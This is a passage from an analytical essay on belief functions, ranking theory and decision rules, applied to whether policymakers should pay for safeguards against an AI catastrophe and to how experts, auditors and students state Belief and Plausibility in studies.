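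Giang and Shenoy acknowledge that their scale can't always make the fine distinctions that probability can. In their example, a homeowner in an earthquake zone believes that an earthquake of intensity 4 on a 12-point scale will occur. The calculation places the danger between the damage from intensity 3 and the damage from intensity 4, and they advise building a house that can withstand intensity 4. The result would be the same if stronger earthquakes were impossible, because their ranks and the damage they do are too high to affect either minimum. The calculation also leaves out the cost of stronger walls. Giang and Shenoy don't present the example as realistic, but a method in which the worst outcomes can have no effect on the result is a poor fit for existential risk.

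In 2020, Spohn proposed adding a rank for how objectionable something is to the rank for how firmly a person disbelieves it. A policymaker who used these sums to choose between options would give each option the lowest sum among its outcomes. Going without a safeguard would get a sum of 0, because one possible outcome, no cost and no catastrophe, is neither objectionable nor disbelieved. Any costly safeguard would get a higher sum and so look worse, no matter how bad the catastrophe.

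More recently, in *Rank-based decision theory and conditional deontic logic*, Spohn (2025) called the extension of ranking theory to decisions "wanting" and described Giang and Shenoy's theory as the only proposal so far. Spohn modifies their theory and connects it to the logic of conditional obligations, which are duties that apply only in certain circumstances. Such duties could be useful for a catastrophe that policymakers disbelieve. For example, legislators could support a law requiring developers to shut down any AI system that starts copying itself, even while believing that no system ever will. A safeguard that someone must pay for in advance is harder to justify, because the policymaker has to weigh a sure cost against a disbelieved harm, and ranks are often too coarse for that.

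## How should a decision be made from a belief function?

Suppose a policymaker can pay $1 billion for a safeguard that is certain to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise cost $20 billion. Given a single probability p of catastrophe, going without the safeguard has an expected loss of $20p billion, so the policymaker should buy it if p is above 0.05. This rule requires a value for p, which a belief function may not supply.

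Lohn imagines two experts who put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. Yager's rule, which turns conflict between experts into ignorance, combines their estimates into the triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. If all of the 0.29 assigned to ignorance belonged to "no catastrophe", the expected loss without the safeguard would be 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, which is less than the safeguard costs. If it all belonged to catastrophe, the expected loss would be 0.32 × 20 = 6.4. *Making Decisions with Belief Functions* points out that no theory can determine what someone should do in such a case without an additional assumption.

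### Rules that always give an answer

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) reviews the main decision rules. These rules treat masses like ordinary probabilities but differ in how they value mass assigned to a set of several outcomes.

The most cautious rule compares options by their lower expected utility, which assumes the worst outcome in every set. The expected loss without the safeguard is then 6.4, so the policymaker buys it. Upper expected utility assumes the best outcome in every set, which reduces the expected loss without the safeguard to 0.6, and the policymaker does not buy it.

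The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed mixing the two. The policymaker chooses a pessimism weight α between 0 and 1 for the worst outcome and gives the rest to the best:

$$6.4\,\alpha + 0.6\,(1-\alpha) = 0.6 + 5.8\,\alpha.$$

The expected loss is more than 1 if α is above about 0.07, so even slight pessimism justifies the safeguard. One proposal sets α automatically, making it larger when there is more ignorance. If α equals the ignorance, which is 0.29 here, the expected loss is about 2.3. Denœux considers this version weakly justified.

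Another rule minimizes expected regret, where regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost. Going without the safeguard brings a regret of 19 if there is a catastrophe, and buying it brings a regret of 1 if there isn't. Where the evidence leaves the outcome open, the rule uses the larger regret, so the expected regret is 0.32 × 19 = 6.08 for going without and 0.97 for buying. A weakness of this rule is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the ranking of the others. In Denœux's example, an investor switches from one stock to another because a third has come on the market, even though the third is not the one to buy.

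Smets's rule uses the pignistic probability, which splits the ignorance equally. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.03 + 0.145 = 0.175 and the expected loss is 3.5, so the policymaker buys the safeguard.

| Rule | Going without the safeguard | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Upper expected utility | Expected loss 0.6 | No |
| Lower expected utility | Expected loss 6.4 | Yes |
| Hurwicz | Expected loss 0.6 + 5.8α | Yes, if α is above about 0.07 |
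| Regret | Expected regret 6.08, against 0.97 for buying | Yes |
| Pignistic | Expected loss 3.5 | Yes |

Smets argued that people who have to bet need probabilities to avoid a sure loss. That argument supports using some probability, but not the pignistic probability in particular. To justify the pignistic probability, Smets added a condition called linearity. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether the policymaker adopts [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] or total ignorance, [0, 0, 1]. Linearity requires that converting each triplet to a probability and then averaging give the same answer as averaging the triplets and then converting. The pignistic method gives 0.3375 in both orders, while normalized Plausibility gives 0.374 when converting first and 0.401 when averaging first.

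Linearity alone does not settle the matter, because C + wI is linear for any fixed weight w. The pignistic probability also depends on the list of outcomes, so the decision can too. If an analyst divided "no catastrophe" into 14 kinds, the pignistic probability of catastrophe would fall to 0.049 and the policymaker would no longer buy the safeguard. Smets proposed fixing a "betting frame" before calculating anything, but Denœux notes that it isn't always clear how to choose one. In his review, an investor who knows nothing about the economy splits one economic scenario into versions with and without life on Mars, and therefore switches stocks on learning that there is none.

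### Rules that can leave options incomparable

Some theorists prefer no answer to one that depends on an arbitrary weight. Under interval dominance, one option beats another only if its highest expected loss is no more than the other's lowest. The safeguard always has a loss of 1, and going without it has an expected loss between 0.6 and 6.4, so neither option beats the other.

Maximality, which Peter Walley introduced, compares two options at the same probability instead of comparing the ends of their ranges. One option beats another if it does better at every probability that fits the belief function. Buying the safeguard saves 20p − 1, which is −0.4 at p = 0.03 and 5.4 at p = 0.32, so again neither option beats the other.

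The two rules can disagree when there are more options. Suppose an emergency plan costs 0.2 and would halve the damage. Its expected loss is 0.2 + 10p, or 0.5 to 3.4. That range overlaps with the range for doing nothing, so interval dominance doesn't rank one above the other. But the plan saves 10p − 0.2 compared with doing nothing, which is at least 0.1 at every probability in the range. Maximality therefore rules out doing nothing and leaves the plan and the full safeguard.

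A stricter rule, e-admissibility, keeps an option only if it is the best option at some probability in the range. If the plan cost 0.6 instead of 0.2, neither alternative would beat it at every probability, so maximality would keep it. E-admissibility would drop it, because doing nothing is better when p is below 0.05 and the full safeguard is better when p is above 0.05.

These rules come from the theory of sets of probabilities, so they fit poorly with Shafer's view that Belief is not a bound on a probability. Denœux thinks maximality at least makes sense on either view. Under maximality, one option is preferred to another if it can be expected to do better even when the unknown facts turn out to favor the other.

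### How the choice of combination rule can settle the policy

Dempster's rule combines the same two experts' opinions into [0.042, 0.958, 0]. The expected loss without the safeguard is 0.85, and because no ignorance is left, the safeguard is not bought under any decision rule. Either expert, acting alone on 15% or 20%, would have bought it.

Combining the experts' beliefs with Yager's rule makes most decision rules give the opposite verdict. Applying the pignistic rule to the combined beliefs gives the same result as averaging the experts' probabilities. This holds for any two experts who report no ignorance.

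Trusting the experts less can also reverse the decision. If an analyst treats each expert as 30% reliable before applying Dempster's rule, the result is [0.078, 0.419, 0.503]. The expected loss is then between 1.6 and 11.6, so every decision rule, even the most optimistic, favors the safeguard, whereas none did when the analyst trusted the experts more.

The analyst's choice of combination rule may therefore settle the policy before anyone asks the policymaker how cautious to be. In this case, the "no" depends on treating both experts as fully reliable and ignoring their starting points, which is a poor basis for refusing a cheap safeguard.

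### Why only the best and worst outcomes count

The main theoretical case for Hurwicz's mixture comes from Jean-Yves Jaffray. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that anyone whose preferences among gambles with known probabilities meet a few conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. In 1989 Jaffray applied the same conditions to gambles described by belief functions. The value of an option is then

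$$U = \sum_{A} m(A)\,U(A),$$

where A is a set of possible results and U(A) is what the person thinks it is worth to get some result in A while knowing nothing more.

Jaffray then added a condition about dominance: if one set has a best result and a worst result at least as good as another's, it is at least as good overall. It follows that only the extremes of a set matter. That seems wrong at first. Surely a prize of $0, $999 or $1,000 is better than a prize of $0, $1 or $1,000? Denœux and Shenoy (2020), in *An interval-valued utility theory for decision making with Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, explain why it need not be. Suppose the prizes depend on which of four states is true, and you have no idea which:

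| State | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $1 | $0 |
| 3 | $1,000 | $999 |
| 4 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Scheme A has the worse-looking list of prizes ($0, $1 or $1,000), but it never pays less than scheme B and sometimes pays more. One can also arrange the same two lists so that scheme B is never worse. If only the list matters, consistency therefore requires indifference between the two. The pignistic rule, applied to the lists, violates this condition because it values A's at about $334 and B's at about $666.

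Wakker (2000), in *Dempster Belief Functions Are Based on the Principle of Complete Ignorance*, traces the idea that only the list matters to how people interpret evidence such as Betty's testimony. On this interpretation, we know the probability that the evidence points to each set of possibilities, but have no information about where in that set the truth lies. Within the set, the principle of complete ignorance classes every claim as certain, impossible or uncertain. No uncertain claim counts as more likely than another, even if it covers more possibilities. Wakker holds that basing decisions on belief functions is reasonable only to the extent that this principle is.

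The principle is attractive because it is objective, in that nobody has to add a probability that the evidence doesn't support. But it gives up strict monotonicity, the rule that an option is better if it is never worse and sometimes better. Suppose catastrophe could come from loss of control over AI or from misuse, the evidence doesn't favor either, and a free filter would prevent only misuse. The filter brings no improvement on the 0.29 of ignorance, where the possible losses are 0 and 20 with or without it. It does help on the 0.03 assigned to catastrophe, where it changes a certain loss of 20 to a loss of 0 or 20. With pessimism weight α, the filter is therefore worth 0.6(1 − α). A complete pessimist (α = 1) would pay nothing for it, while a Bayesian who put the probability of misuse at half of 0.175 would pay up to 1.75.

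Jaffray and Wakker (1994) defend this result in *Decision Making with Belief Functions*. They point out that the theory never ranks the worse option above the better one, only equal to it, and that Bayesians are also indifferent to improvements in cases to which they assign zero probability. They also considered breaking ties in favor of the dominant option, but indifference would then no longer be transitive: someone could be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, yet strictly prefer A to C.

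The comparison with Bayesians is not very reassuring, because a Bayesian who ignores misuse has judged that it has no chance of happening, while this policymaker doesn't know. Most real safeguards are partial, and belief function theory undervalues them when there is no evidence about each route to catastrophe. Ranking theory had similar trouble with partial safeguards. An analyst can reduce the problem for belief functions by collecting such evidence, which moves mass off the whole frame.

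### Interval utilities, goals and other foundations

Denœux and Shenoy rebuild the theory using Dempster's rule, which isn't part of Jaffray's conditions, and they don't require people to have an exact pessimism weight. They ask how the policymaker would compare total ignorance about the result with a gamble of known probability. In one of their examples, a person prefers ignorance if the gamble's chance of the better result is 0.2 or less, prefers the gamble if that chance is 0.3 or more, and can't decide in between. That person's pessimism weight is therefore a range, from 0.7 to 0.8.

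With these weights, going without the safeguard has an expected loss of between 4.7 and 5.2. Both are well above 1, so the person should buy it despite being undecided about the weight. In general, one option beats another if it is at least as good at both ends of the interval. Buying the safeguard and going without it are incomparable only if 0.07 lies strictly inside the person's range of weights.

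Zhou, Qin and colleagues use no pessimism weight in *Basic Utility Theory for Belief Functions*. They rank one set of results above another only if its best and worst results are both at least as good. This rule doesn't settle the choice about the safeguard, but any ranking it does give holds for every pessimism weight.

Shafer objected to the starting point these theories share, that people have utilities ready to state. In a paper he wrote in 1982 and published in 2016, which Denœux summarizes, Shafer argued that giving a utility to an outcome already involves guessing what would happen next. The figure of 20 for the damage from a catastrophe, for example, depends on how well society would recover. Shafer proposed that people choose goals instead, give each one a weight, and score an option by

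$$\sum_i w_i\,\big(\mathrm{Bel}(A_i) + \mathrm{Pl}(A_i)\big),$$

where Aᵢ is the claim that the option achieves goal i.

Suppose the policymaker's goals are to avoid catastrophe, with weight 20, and to save the cost of the safeguard, with weight 1. An option's score is the sum, over the goals, of each goal's weight times the Belief plus the Plausibility that the option achieves it. Buying the safeguard is sure to achieve the first goal and fail at the second, so it scores 20 × 2 = 40. Going without it scores 20 × (0.68 + 0.97) + 1 × 2 = 35. The safeguard scores higher, as it does under the pignistic rule, because adding Belief and Plausibility amounts to splitting the ignorance equally between the two sides. But this score doesn't change if someone divides "no catastrophe" into 14 kinds, because an option either achieves a goal or doesn't. That is an advantage, though choosing the weights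 20 and 1 is hardly easier than stating utilities. Denœux and Shenoy think the method needs more development before anyone can apply it widely.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith had argued that belief functions are the best model of degrees of belief, so he needed a decision theory to go with them. *Acting on belief functions* (Smith 2023) takes a more abstract approach than the economists and engineers, starting from the idea of a rational decision in light of someone's beliefs and desires.

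### Is the pessimism weight a hidden probability?

A Bayesian may suspect that the pessimism weight brings back the probability that belief functions were supposed to avoid. With weight α, the quantity 0.03 + 0.29α looks like a probability of catastrophe, and the policymaker buys the safeguard exactly when it is more than 0.05. Thomas Strat, an early advocate of the constant weight, interpreted it as the decision-maker's probability that the missing information would turn out badly.

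For a single decision, the Bayesian is right. The difference appears when the same person faces several decisions, because the weight goes to whichever outcome is worse for the option being evaluated, and that is not always catastrophe. Suppose the weight α is 0.7. A policymaker deciding about the safeguard acts as if the probability of catastrophe were 0.233. A bystander with the same triplet and weight, who would lose nothing in a catastrophe, is offered a ticket that pays 20 if one happens. The worse outcome for the bystander is no catastrophe, so they value the ticket as if the probability of catastrophe were 0.117. The two figures are equal only when the weight is 0.5.

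Many people's choices follow this pattern. Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People often prefer winning $100 on red to winning it on black, but also prefer winning on "black or yellow" to winning on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite. With α at 0.7, bets on red, black, "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" are worth as much as known chances of 0.33, 0.20, 0.67 and 0.53 of winning the $100, which matches both preferences. Under the pignistic rule, the two bets in each pair are worth the same.

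These choices violate the sure-thing principle, a condition of standard Bayesian decision theory. Under this principle, if two options give the same result when some event happens, changing that shared result should not affect the choice between them. The two pairs of bets differ only in what both bets in a pair pay on yellow. Jaffray and Wakker keep the principle for events whose Belief equals their Plausibility, and show that this weaker version, with a continuity condition, leads to Jaffray's formula. The main dispute is whether it is rational to give up the principle for other events, and this isn't settled by showing that many people do so.

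Experiments also suggest that pessimism is well above 0.07, at least for small prizes. Denœux and Shenoy discuss an urn that has exactly one red ball, with the rest in unknown proportions of five other colors. People choose a color and win $100 if a ball of that color is drawn. In informal trials, everyone chose red when the urn had seven balls or fewer, and several people switched to another color when it had eight or more. According to the theory, someone who switches at eight has a pessimism weight between 0.83 and 0.86. However, with an urn of 1,000 numbered balls, many people preferred unknown proportions to a known chance of 1 in 1,000, so attitudes toward ignorance may depend on the size of the probabilities.

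A better objection is that the evidence supports the weight no more than it supports a Bayesian's starting probability. The defender can agree, because the weight is meant to express how much risk someone is willing to take when the evidence runs out, not to describe the evidence. An elected official has a better claim to decide that than an expert on AI. Keeping the triplet and the weight separate lets voters see which judgments came from the experts and which from the official.

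### Changing course after learning nothing

Decisions based on belief functions can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose someone who knows whether a catastrophe is coming secretly tosses a fair coin. They reveal only whether the coin "matches", meaning that it landed heads and a catastrophe is coming, or it landed tails and none is. As in Gelman's boxer and wrestler example, neither answer is evidence about whether a catastrophe is coming. But after either answer, Dempster's rule changes [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] to about [0.25, 0.75, 0], and the expected loss without the safeguard becomes 5.0.

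A complete optimist, who at first puts the loss at 0.6, would refuse the safeguard at a price of 1 but buy it at that price after hearing either answer. A complete pessimist would buy it at a price of 6 beforehand and refuse it at that price afterwards. Someone using the pignistic rule would refuse it at a price of 4 beforehand and buy it at that price afterwards. All three know in advance that they will change their minds.

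Dempster's rule causes this problem more than the decision rules do. If the policymaker updated a set of probabilities instead, the range would stay at 0.03 to 0.32 and the decision would not change. But sets of probabilities can also cause problems over time, because the same answer would make the policymaker's opinion about the coin vaguer. According to Denœux, Teddy Seidenfeld has argued for e-admissibility over lower expected utility in sequences of decisions.

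Wakker deliberately leaves the question open. His argument requires two options to be equivalent if they come with the same information about their results, but it doesn't require preferences before a message to agree with preferences after it. This keeps the theory consistent but doesn't settle which preferences a policymaker should follow. One remedy is to choose a complete plan at the start and stick to it, for example by writing into law the response to each possible test result. This works only if legislators can list the possible results in advance, which is hard for research on AI.

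### Does incomparability paralyze?

Interval dominance and maximality rank neither buying the safeguard nor going without it above the other. A government that acts only when the rule ranks acting higher will therefore stay with the default, which here is no safeguard.

Wakker objects to incomparability for a related reason. Economists infer people's preferences from their choices, and a person who faces a choice must choose something. If a choice between incomparable options reveals no preference, economists need another way to learn the person's preferences, such as asking them.

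With incomparable options, a series of permissible choices can also leave a person with a worse option than they started with. A policymaker who has the emergency plan that costs 0.2 might exchange it for the full safeguard, since the two are incomparable. Later they might cancel the safeguard and do nothing, since those two are incomparable as well. But doing nothing is worse than the original plan at every probability in the range.

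The natural reply is that the policymaker should remember which options they have given up, and not accept anything worse than one of them. Maximality is also useful as a first step, because it eliminates doing nothing whenever the cheap plan is available, without any assumption about pessimism. The policymaker can then choose between the plan and the full safeguard using a pessimism weight α. The full safeguard is better if 0.2 + 10p is more than 1, where p = 0.03 + 0.29α, so it is better when α is more than about 0.17. Debating publicly whether a government should be that cautious would be more useful than debating whether the true probability of catastrophe is 4% or 18%.

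### Can pessimism justify almost any precaution?

Cautious rules may require too much precaution, because ignorance alone can make Plausibility high. A complete pessimist with the triplet [0, 0, 1] would pay up to 20 for the safeguard, as much as if the catastrophe were certain. The same reasoning would apply to any conceivable disaster that nobody could rule out.

Pessimism could also lead someone to reject the precaution. Suppose the safeguard might itself cause a loss of 20, for example by delaying a medical breakthrough, with a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 0.3. The pessimist now puts the expected loss from buying it at 1 + 6 = 7, which is more than the 6.4 expected without it, and refuses. The decision therefore depends on which disasters people have thought of. A moderate pessimism weight α reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because total ignorance still counts as a probability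 of α.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends a form of caution that doesn't depend on complete pessimism. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the human species. A triplet would need a Plausibility of catastrophe below 0.0000001 to meet that standard.

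Under Price's principle, the choice of decision rule doesn't matter if the loss is large enough. The safeguard breaks even when the probability of catastrophe equals the safeguard's cost divided by the loss. If the loss is 20 times the cost, this threshold is 0.05, which lies between the Belief of 0.03 and the Plausibility of 0.32, so different rules can lead to different decisions. If the loss is more than about 33 times the cost, the threshold falls below 0.03 and even the complete optimist buys the safeguard. With the value of 0.042 from Dempster's rule, a loss of 24 times the cost is enough.

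Critics call the danger in such reasoning "Pascal's mugging", meaning that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone can block anything by claiming it might cause a sufficiently enormous disaster. Price answers that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that leading AI scientists give probabilities that are far from tiny.

This answer works when the experts' concern is expressed as Belief, but not when the whole case for a precaution comes from Plausibility, because a mugger's invented story also has a Plausibility of 1 until someone finds evidence against it. Price's principle is also mainly about which risks to take seriously, and much of the paper criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* for dismissing existential risk from AI. Taking a risk seriously can be as cheap as funding research, which may replace ignorance with evidence for or against the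 risk. Before adopting an expensive or harmful precaution, a policymaker should ask for some Belief in the catastrophe, and for the Belief and Plausibility of whatever the precaution might cause.

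## Can experts state Belief, Plausibility or ranks reliably?

Someone must supply the numbers before any rule can be used to combine opinions or act on them. The basic theory covers how to calculate with belief functions but not how to obtain them, as Denœux (2019) points out in *Methods for building belief functions*. Lohn made up the triplets in the brief for illustration, so the evidence on whether people can state such numbers comes mainly from students, auditors and climate scientists.

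### A murder with seven suspects

Curley (2007), in *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, gave 66 graduate students an imaginary murder case with seven suspects. They read 18 pieces of evidence, each pointing to one or more suspects. One, for example, showed that the victim had recently fired suspects A, B and E. For each piece, the students divided the mass among any sets of suspects they chose, which could include the set of all seven. Later they judged the same evidence two and three pieces at a time.

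In 95% of the answers about single pieces of evidence, the students put mass only on the suspects the evidence pointed to or on the whole list. Curley and Golden (1994), in *Using belief functions to represent degrees of belief*, had already concluded that people could learn the format, but only 59% of the answers in that experiment fit this pattern. Curley attributes the improvement to better training. Before the murder case, the students heard what it means to give mass to a group, saw seven worked examples and practiced on a car theft case.

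Curley adds that nobody in the later study consistently gave the leftover mass to the other suspects, which implies that some people did in 1994. Those people treated weak evidence against one group of suspects as evidence against all the others. An AI expert who is 20% certain of catastrophe and therefore reports [0.2, 0.8, 0] would be making the same mistake.

The students also sensibly expressed less ignorance as they received more evidence. On average they left 0.53 of the mass on the whole list after one piece of evidence, 0.32 after two and 0.20 after three, although nobody had told them how to combine evidence.

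The students agreed much less about the numbers. Their average mass for a missing alibi was 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so answers as far apart as 0.2 and 0.84 were ordinary. In earlier experiments by Golden, people who judged the same evidence twice gave fairly consistent numbers, but Curley saw room for improvement. The students' task was easier than an AI expert's, because a table showed them which suspects each piece of evidence pointed to.

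Evidence about AI often conflicts, and the students reacted to conflict in different ways. Curley compared their answers with the results of applying Dempster's rule and Yager's rule to each student's own judgments of the single pieces of evidence. On average the students left 0.27 of the mass on the whole list, close to the 0.25 from Dempster's rule and well below the 0.44 from Yager's. But two thirds of the answers lay outside the range between the two rules. Of the 25 students with a consistent pattern, 17 stayed confident when the evidence conflicted. The other eight withdrew their support and left an average of 0.56 uncommitted, compared with 0.37 under Dempster's rule.

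Two AI experts who had read the same conflicting studies could report very different amounts of ignorance just because one finds contradictions more unsettling. An analyst who treated their figures as measurements of the evidence alone would miss that they also reflect the experts' temperaments.

The students also moved mass from groups to individuals more readily than the evidence justified. After three pieces of evidence that did not conflict, they gave single suspects an average of 0.59 in the cases where single suspects received anything, compared with 0.32 under Dempster's rule. Curley suspects that they were preparing for a decision, since the police can charge only one murderer. Experts asked to divide catastrophe into kinds might likewise name "misuse" or "loss of control" when their evidence doesn't show which of the two is more likely. Curley suggests a simpler form that lets people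 assign mass only to single outcomes and to the whole list. If the outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, that form is Lohn's triplet.

### Auditors with triplets and auditors with probabilities

Auditors have more practice than students at judging evidence, and the theory has a following in their field. Srivastava and Shafer (2008) argued that Plausibility matches auditors' intuitive idea of risk better than probability does. Before checking anything, an auditor may set the risk of an error in a company's accounts at the maximum, 1. A Plausibility of 1 means only that the auditor has no evidence against an error yet, whereas a probability of 1 would mean that the accounts are certainly wrong.

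Studies of how auditors reason have produced mixed results. When 49 experienced auditors could answer in terms of either probabilities or belief functions, a statistically significant share gave answers that fit belief functions but not probabilities. But when Mock and colleagues recorded auditors thinking aloud in 1997, most reasoned in a way that fit probability.

Fukukawa and Mock, in *Auditors' Evidence Evaluation and Aggregation Using Beliefs and Probabilities*, compared triplets with probabilities directly. They randomly assigned 48 auditors from large Japanese firms, with an average of 9.6 years of experience, to answer in one format or the other. The auditors judged three claims about the money that customers owed an imaginary manufacturer, both before and after seeing evidence: that the debts existed, that the company had valued them correctly, and that it had recorded them accurately.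 The table shows their average answers for the risk that each claim was false.

| Claim | When | Belief that it is false | Plausibility that it is false | Probability (other group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The debts exist | Before | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| | After | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Their value is right | Before | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| | After | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| The records are accurate | Before | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
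| | After | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

These results support Lohn's guess that people will give a lower number for how certain they are than for how probable something is. They also count against Lohn's suspicion that experts who state a "probability" are really reporting a Belief, because the auditors' probabilities were well above the Beliefs and well below the Plausibilities.

For the second claim, the triplets showed a change that the probabilities barely reflected. The evidence about the value of the debts was mixed, and the average probability of an error moved only from 0.48 to 0.47. The average triplet, which lists belief in an error, belief in no error and ignorance, went from [0.20, 0.14, 0.66] to [0.31, 0.25, 0.44]. The auditors had found evidence on both sides, which reduced their ignorance by a third.

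We can also use these data to check which conversion from triplet to probability matches how people think. The next table shows the results of applying Lohn's formula and the pignistic formula to the average triplets after the evidence. The last column gives the averages that Fukukawa and Mock calculated with normalized Plausibility.

| Risk of error in | Probability group | C/(C + N) | C + I/2 | Normalized Plausibility |
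|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Value | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| The accounts overall | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Normalized Plausibility comes closest in every row, and Lohn's formula is furthest off. Before the evidence, no formula was clearly best. The comparison is rough because different people gave the triplets and the probabilities, but it gives no reason to prefer C/(C + N).

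Fukukawa and Mock's sample is too small to support their conclusion that auditors make essentially the same assessments in both formats. The converted triplets did not differ significantly from the probabilities, but with about 24 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more. The evidence that triplets have an advantage is also weak. For the third claim, 80% of the triplet group read reassuring evidence as reassuring, compared with 50% of the probability group, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08) and there was no similar difference for the other two claims.

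Neither format helped the auditors combine their judgments. The accounts are right only if all three claims are true, so the probability that they are right cannot exceed that of the least probable claim. Yet the probability group gave a 0.53 chance that the value was right and a 0.65 chance that everything was. The triplet group did worse, with a Belief of 0.25 that the value was right and 0.57 that everything was. Fukukawa and Mock suggest that the auditors may have seen the three pieces of evidence as related. That could explain why they did not multiply the probabilities, which would have given about 0.27, but not why they were more confident that everything was right than that the value was.

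The same problem could affect AI surveys in any format. An expert who judges the overall strength of the evidence for catastrophe has to combine many steps mentally, while the auditors had to combine only three. An analyst could avoid the problem by asking experts about each step and calculating the combined result.

Mock and Fukukawa (2011), in *Audit Risk Assessments Using Belief versus Probability*, found that auditors' assessments also depended on whether a claim was worded positively or negatively. They repeated the experiment with American auditors in *Auditors' Risk Assessments* (2016), and the auditors again saw more risk when the wording was negative. Some of the other results did not replicate, especially for judgments made after seeing the evidence.

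### Comparing instead of measuring

Some researchers doubt that experts should state masses. In *Using pairwise comparisons to estimate mass assignments in evidence theory*, Brunelli and Destercke (2026) point out that most methods for finding masses start from objective data and very few from expert opinion. They propose asking experts only for ratios. Suppose an AI expert judges the support for "no catastrophe" to be three times that for catastrophe, and the support committed to neither to be twice that for "no catastrophe". The three masses are then in the proportion 1 : 3 : 6, which gives the triplet [0.1, 0.3, 0.6].

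A third comparison checks the first two, which together imply that ignorance is six times as large as the support for catastrophe. If the expert says four times instead, the answers are inconsistent, and the analyst can ask again or compromise. One standard compromise takes the geometric mean of each mass's ratios to all three masses, including itself, and then rescales the three means to sum to 1. The result is about [0.12, 0.32, 0.56].

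The masses always sum to one, which solves one of the problems with Lohn's separate questions. But the method can't give a set zero mass unless the expert first removes it from the comparison, and someone who has never thought in these terms may not know what "twice as much ignorance as evidence" means. Brunelli and Destercke tested the method with simulations, not with people.

*Introducing Incomparability in Modeling*, by Boutheina Ben Yaghlane and colleagues, describes a method that needs even less from the expert. It builds a belief function from the expert's qualitative preferences between claims. The expert doesn't have to compare every pair, and the method can handle inconsistent answers. This is easy for the expert, but an ordering contains little information. "The evidence against catastrophe is stronger than the evidence for it" fits both [0.1, 0.3, 0.6] and [0.4, 0.5, 0.1], so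 the choice between them would depend on the method, not the expert.

### How surprised would you be?

A natural way to elicit a rank is to ask people how surprised they would be if a claim turned out to be true, since disbelieving something is much like expecting to be surprised by it. In *Behavioural And Theoretical Support for Ranking Theory as an Alternative Model*, Go and Anderson ran five experiments with undergraduates at the University of Waterloo in Canada. In the first three, with 168, 63 and 200 students, they asked questions such as how surprised the students would be if a house in Toronto lost value over five years. Students could answer from 0 (not surprising) to infinity (impossible).

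Most students obeyed the law of negation, which forbids disbelieving both a claim and its opposite. Go and Anderson take this as a sign that people can use ranks consistently. The students also filled in a grid of 100 cells to show how likely they thought each outcome was. If ranks were just probabilities on a logarithmic scale, a logarithmic formula should closely predict the ranks from the grid answers, but it explained only 3.9% of the variation in the ranks.

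Go and Anderson infer that ranks measure something different from probability. The low figure could also mean that the students used an unfamiliar scale more or less at random, or that each student used a different unit. If one student adds 1 to the rank whenever an outcome becomes ten times less likely, and another adds 5, both follow a logarithmic formula exactly, but their pooled answers look disordered. Asking the same students again a week later would have helped separate noise from a real difference.

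The match was better when the students could observe frequencies. In the fourth experiment they played hide-and-seek against computer opponents that chose among three rooms with fixed probabilities. The logarithmic formula then explained 55.4% of the variation. When an opponent used all three rooms equally often, 58% of the students gave ranks that fit this pattern, while 34% gave probabilities that did. But equal ranks are easier to give than equal probabilities, because a student who finds no room surprising can write 0 three times, whereas a student who gives probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30% counts as wrong. Go and Anderson excluded 67 of the 268 participants for not following instructions.

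The fifth experiment used Ellsberg's urn of red, black and yellow balls. Over four rounds of betting, about 31% of 291 students consistently preferred red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". This pattern is the usual sign of ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds. Only 8.6% showed it when they stated ranks. Go and Anderson conclude that ranks give a less biased measure of belief.

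However, ranks that follow the rules of ranking theory can't show this pattern. If black is more surprising than red, its rank is above 0. Its opposite, "red or yellow", must then have rank 0, and "black or yellow" can't be less surprising than rank 0. The 8.6% had therefore broken the law of negation, and the others could not have shown the pattern without breaking the theory's rules, however much they disliked unknown odds.

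Another published figure suggests that more students broke the law. The students ranked red, black, "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", which form two pairs of opposites, so at least half of all their answers should have been 0. Go and Anderson report a median of 4. If that median covers all four claims, many students must have disbelieved both a claim and its opposite. The ranks also did not correlate significantly with the bets, so a policymaker could have learned almost nothing from them about what these students would choose to do.

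### Do scientists' opinions fit a single probability?

If experts' opinions already fit single probabilities, there is less need for another format. Millner, Calel and colleagues (2012) tested this on 29 climate scientists in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* They asked each scientist for low, median and high estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and then offered bets.

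Suppose a scientist's median is 3°C, and they are indifferent between a $50 bet on a value above 3°C and the same bet on a value below it. They are also indifferent between betting on red and betting on blue when an urn holds 50 balls of each color. Red and a value above 3°C both seem to have a probability of one half, so the scientist should be indifferent between betting the $50 on either. If they definitely prefer one of these two bets, no single probability can describe their opinion.

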